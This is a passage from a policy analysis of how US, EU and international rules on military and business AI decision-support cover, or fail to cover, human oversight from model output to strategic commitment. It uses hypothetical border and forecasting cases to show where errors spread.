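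No experiment seems to have given a successor the same AI analysis as the predecessor, so the remedy is also an inference. When the company replaces its chief executive, it should change the evidence the new one starts with. Before opening the forecast, the new chief executive could estimate demand from signed orders and call the customer whose stockpiling the software had mistaken for lasting growth. Likewise, a new commander at the border should look at the photographs and send someone to check inside the shed before reading the two-page summary.

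## What do existing rules require?

An army could adopt any of these checks voluntarily, but existing rules require few of them. Those few mostly apply early in the chain, when software produces an output and somebody first accepts it.

### Why the main US directive leaves out decision support

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use.

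The directive mentions software that points out possible targets to an operator, but only as part of a weapon. It covers a missile that steers itself to a building somebody has chosen, but not a separate program that suggested the building. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to an assumption that such programs preserve human judgment because they don't carry out the attack. They think this is wrong because the software narrows the options before a person considers them.

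The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update to the directive, also requires an annual review. A week after the memorandum came out, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defense secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' targeting recommendations. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

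CSIS wants the update to cover software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But its proposed definition still depends on whether a system can select and attack targets without an operator. Software that labels a shed but leaves people to select and attack targets would probably remain outside that definition.

### Testing models under section 1533

Section 1533 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 applies to AI models whether or not they are part of a weapon. It requires a team of Pentagon technology officials to write a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses, including their performance, documentation and security. The act sets no minimum level of performance. The framework is due in June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are due in January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Developers release new models several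 times a year, so some of today's systems may no longer be in use by then.

A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Image-labelling software would easily qualify, but a program that advises a dozen war planners would not, even though its mistakes go through fewer steps before reaching a strategic commitment. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how the department will assess systems with few users.

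An assessment could have shown the border army how often its software mislabels farm buildings, which would have helped it decide which labels to check, but it would not have ensured that the commander's summary included the 71 per cent figure.

### Congress after the Minab strike

In June 2026, a little over three months after the strike, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on military AI to its draft of the next defence act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the systems, which would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban it from nuclear targeting. Much of the testing would be done by an office whose budget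 the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could eventually supply some of the missing figures on how many routine errors occur and how far they spread, but only if units report mistakes that did no harm. Such mistakes are easy to leave out, for example when somebody corrects a false depot label the next morning.

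Other proposals mention decision support more directly. Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require accountable individuals for weapon systems whose AI recommends targets or courses of action. Lawyers could still dispute whether software that does not fire weapons is part of a weapon system. Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists intelligence support for lethal targeting and decision support in "time-sensitive operations" among "high-consequence" uses of AI. The border summary took a week to write, so it might not qualify as either. The House draft of the defence act would give the Pentagon a year to write procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends any use of force that involves AI.

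The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version stalled that month when a motion to begin debating it received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). The final act may differ from both.

Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Human judgment is still the main safeguard in the Senate committee's draft.

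### Standards for intelligence analysts

The most direct response to the Iraq failure is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis in the US intelligence agencies. Congress called for such standards in 2004, and the director of national intelligence issued the directive in 2007 and revised it in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain their judgments are and why, and consider alternatives. They must also state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Under these rules, the 2002 estimate would have had to disclose that its figure of 500 tons depended on how analysts interpreted a tanker truck.

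The directive also gives fixed meanings to terms for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent. If someone had multiplied the three analysts' figures in the earlier example, the commander would have received the combined probability of 51 per cent as a "roughly even chance" of an attack.

Compliance can be hard to check reliably. In 2019 Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues found that individual reviewers often disagreed about how well a report met the standards, though the average rating from at least three reviewers was more reliable.

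The directive applies when information passes from one level to the next, but only inside the intelligence agencies. It does not bind a minister who quotes a report or an operations officer who condenses ten of them into two pages. The American officials who left the dissent about Iraq's aluminium tubes out of their speeches would not have broken any of its standards.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

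Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for their tendency to rely too much on AI. Awareness may not help much, since clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues apparently misread missing predictions despite a warning.

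The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This resembles the independent second review that would have helped with the shed.

However, the act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Among civilian systems, only certain uses count as high-risk. Deciding who receives welfare benefits is one of them, but the act might not cover a scheme as simple as Robodebt, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. The manufacturer's demand forecast isn't a high-risk use.

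Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed it to December 2027 for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

### International commitments

More than 50 governments have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers decision support as well as weapons. It also calls for training to reduce automation bias among both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use, so it reaches further up the hierarchy than most rules do. But it isn't legally binding, nobody inspects compliance, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

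At the United Nations, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, but its mandate does not cover decision support. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in general in 2024, affirming that international law applies and asking governments for their views. This process has so far produced no new obligations. Agreement may be getting harder to reach. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration, and neither the United States nor China did so.

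### Proposals for decision-support systems

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack involving AI-generated targets, and operators would carefully review every target at every stage of targeting. They also want lawyers to review these systems as they review weapons, and want the systems to keep readable records of their reasoning.

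A duty assigned to a named person is harder to ignore than a general duty of care. But that person also has more to defend afterwards and, if Staw was right about self-justification, would find a mistake harder to admit. Reviewing every target takes a lot of time. With five stages and ten minutes per review, 1,000 targets would need more than 800 hours. If the reviewers all consulted the same database, they could also repeat the Belgrade mistake at every stage. Neither measure would have applied to the border story, because the army attacked nothing.

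CSET concentrates on the unit that uses the software. Besides the examinations, certification and incident records described earlier, it recommends that units prepare to change the software's settings when conditions or their tolerance of risk change. For instance, a unit could require more confidence before accepting a depot label at harvest time. But a frightened headquarters could also lower the required confidence in a crisis, when false alarms do the most damage, so someone outside the unit should probably approve such changes.

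Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects recommendations from an Australian National University project on decisions to go to war. These recommendations come closest to addressing the moment when a government commits to war. Benjamin Zala, an expert on nuclear politics, wants governments to assess the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence as well as in launch orders, and to limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for. In the border case, a similar limit might have let an unconfirmed label justify sending a drone but not a brigade.

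Ashley Deeks, a law professor, argues that a state probably breaks international law if it uses force because of an AI error, unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. Governments could publicly clarify what care they must take, which would give leaders a legal reason to check a premise before acting on it. The law would still place few limits on moving the brigade, because a state can ordinarily move troops within its own territory. Deeks also recommends that governments be open about their reviews of AI errors, with inquiries into civilian casualties as a possible model. The Pentagon's months of silence about Minab suggest that governments may not follow that model in the most important cases.

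Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who study international relations, suggest that AI could help leaders notice when an adversary is acting out of fear. With that help, the border government might have asked whether the neighbour's troops were responding to its own brigade. Wheeler and Holmes base their suggestion on theory and thought experiments about past crises.

### The case against more rules

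The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption while competitors deployed it with little regard for human oversight. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CSIS adds that Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, so an army that waits falls further behind. Slow adoption could do far more harm than a few wrong labels if it leads to losing a war.

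This argument is strong for defending a ship against drones, but much weaker for a brigade that needs two days to reach the border or a factory that takes years to build, where an hour's check adds almost no delay. CSIS wants armed forces to experiment sooner, in exercises, and to measure how their systems fail. It doesn't ask for less testing.

Rules can also become a formality. An officer who must sign for 200 targets a day, nearly all of them valid, may soon stop looking closely, but everyone who later sees the signature may count it as a second opinion. The rule could then make an error more convincing than if no one had signed. The 2026 defence act created a committee on advanced AI without its own staff or budget, and requires it to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues worry about a similar outcome for this committee.

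Detailed rules go out of date quickly. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that strict rules on autonomous weapons could expire after a year or two unless Congress renews them, which would force Congress to find out whether the rules had worked.

### The links that no rule reaches

The table compares the main rules with the five oversight points.

| Oversight point | Rules that apply now | Rules on the way or proposed | What they leave out |
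|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's output | Directive 3000.09, for weapons | Section 1533 assessments; Article 14, for listed civilian uses | Military systems with few users; most business forecasts |
| First human acceptance | Training under the Political Declaration, which is voluntary | Article 14; the Senate committee's draft | Any test of whether people catch errors |
| Handover between levels | Directive 203, for US intelligence analysts | None specific to this point | Summaries and speeches by everyone else |
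| Moment of commitment | General law on war and on company decisions | The Australian project's recommendations | A duty to test the factual premises |
| Review afterwards | General limits on military operations | The Senate committee's incident repository | A duty to reconsider the commitment when a premise fails |

None of these rules requires anyone to check whether several signs depend on the same label. Directive 203 comes close because it requires analysts to disclose the assumptions their arguments depend on. But it applies to one report at a time, so five reports could each meet its standards while all relying on the same label.

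Older laws do apply to commitments, but they mostly concern authority and procedure. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 after Vietnam, requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to end their involvement after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The report must explain the circumstances that made the action necessary, but nobody has to verify them. Presidents have often disputed how far the law binds them.

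Company law offers a closer model. In 1985 Delaware's highest court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, with little information about its value. A board can therefore have a legal duty to inform itself before it decides. But Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from their staff and from carefully chosen experts. The manufacturer's directors could probably have relied on a manager's report based on the faulty forecast, without asking about the customer whose stockpiling had caused the software's error.

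The rules described here cover persistence even less. The second analyst in the border story may have had a duty to correct the database, but none of them would have required anyone to find the summaries that used the label, tell the commander which of the five signs had failed, or decide again whether the brigade should stay.
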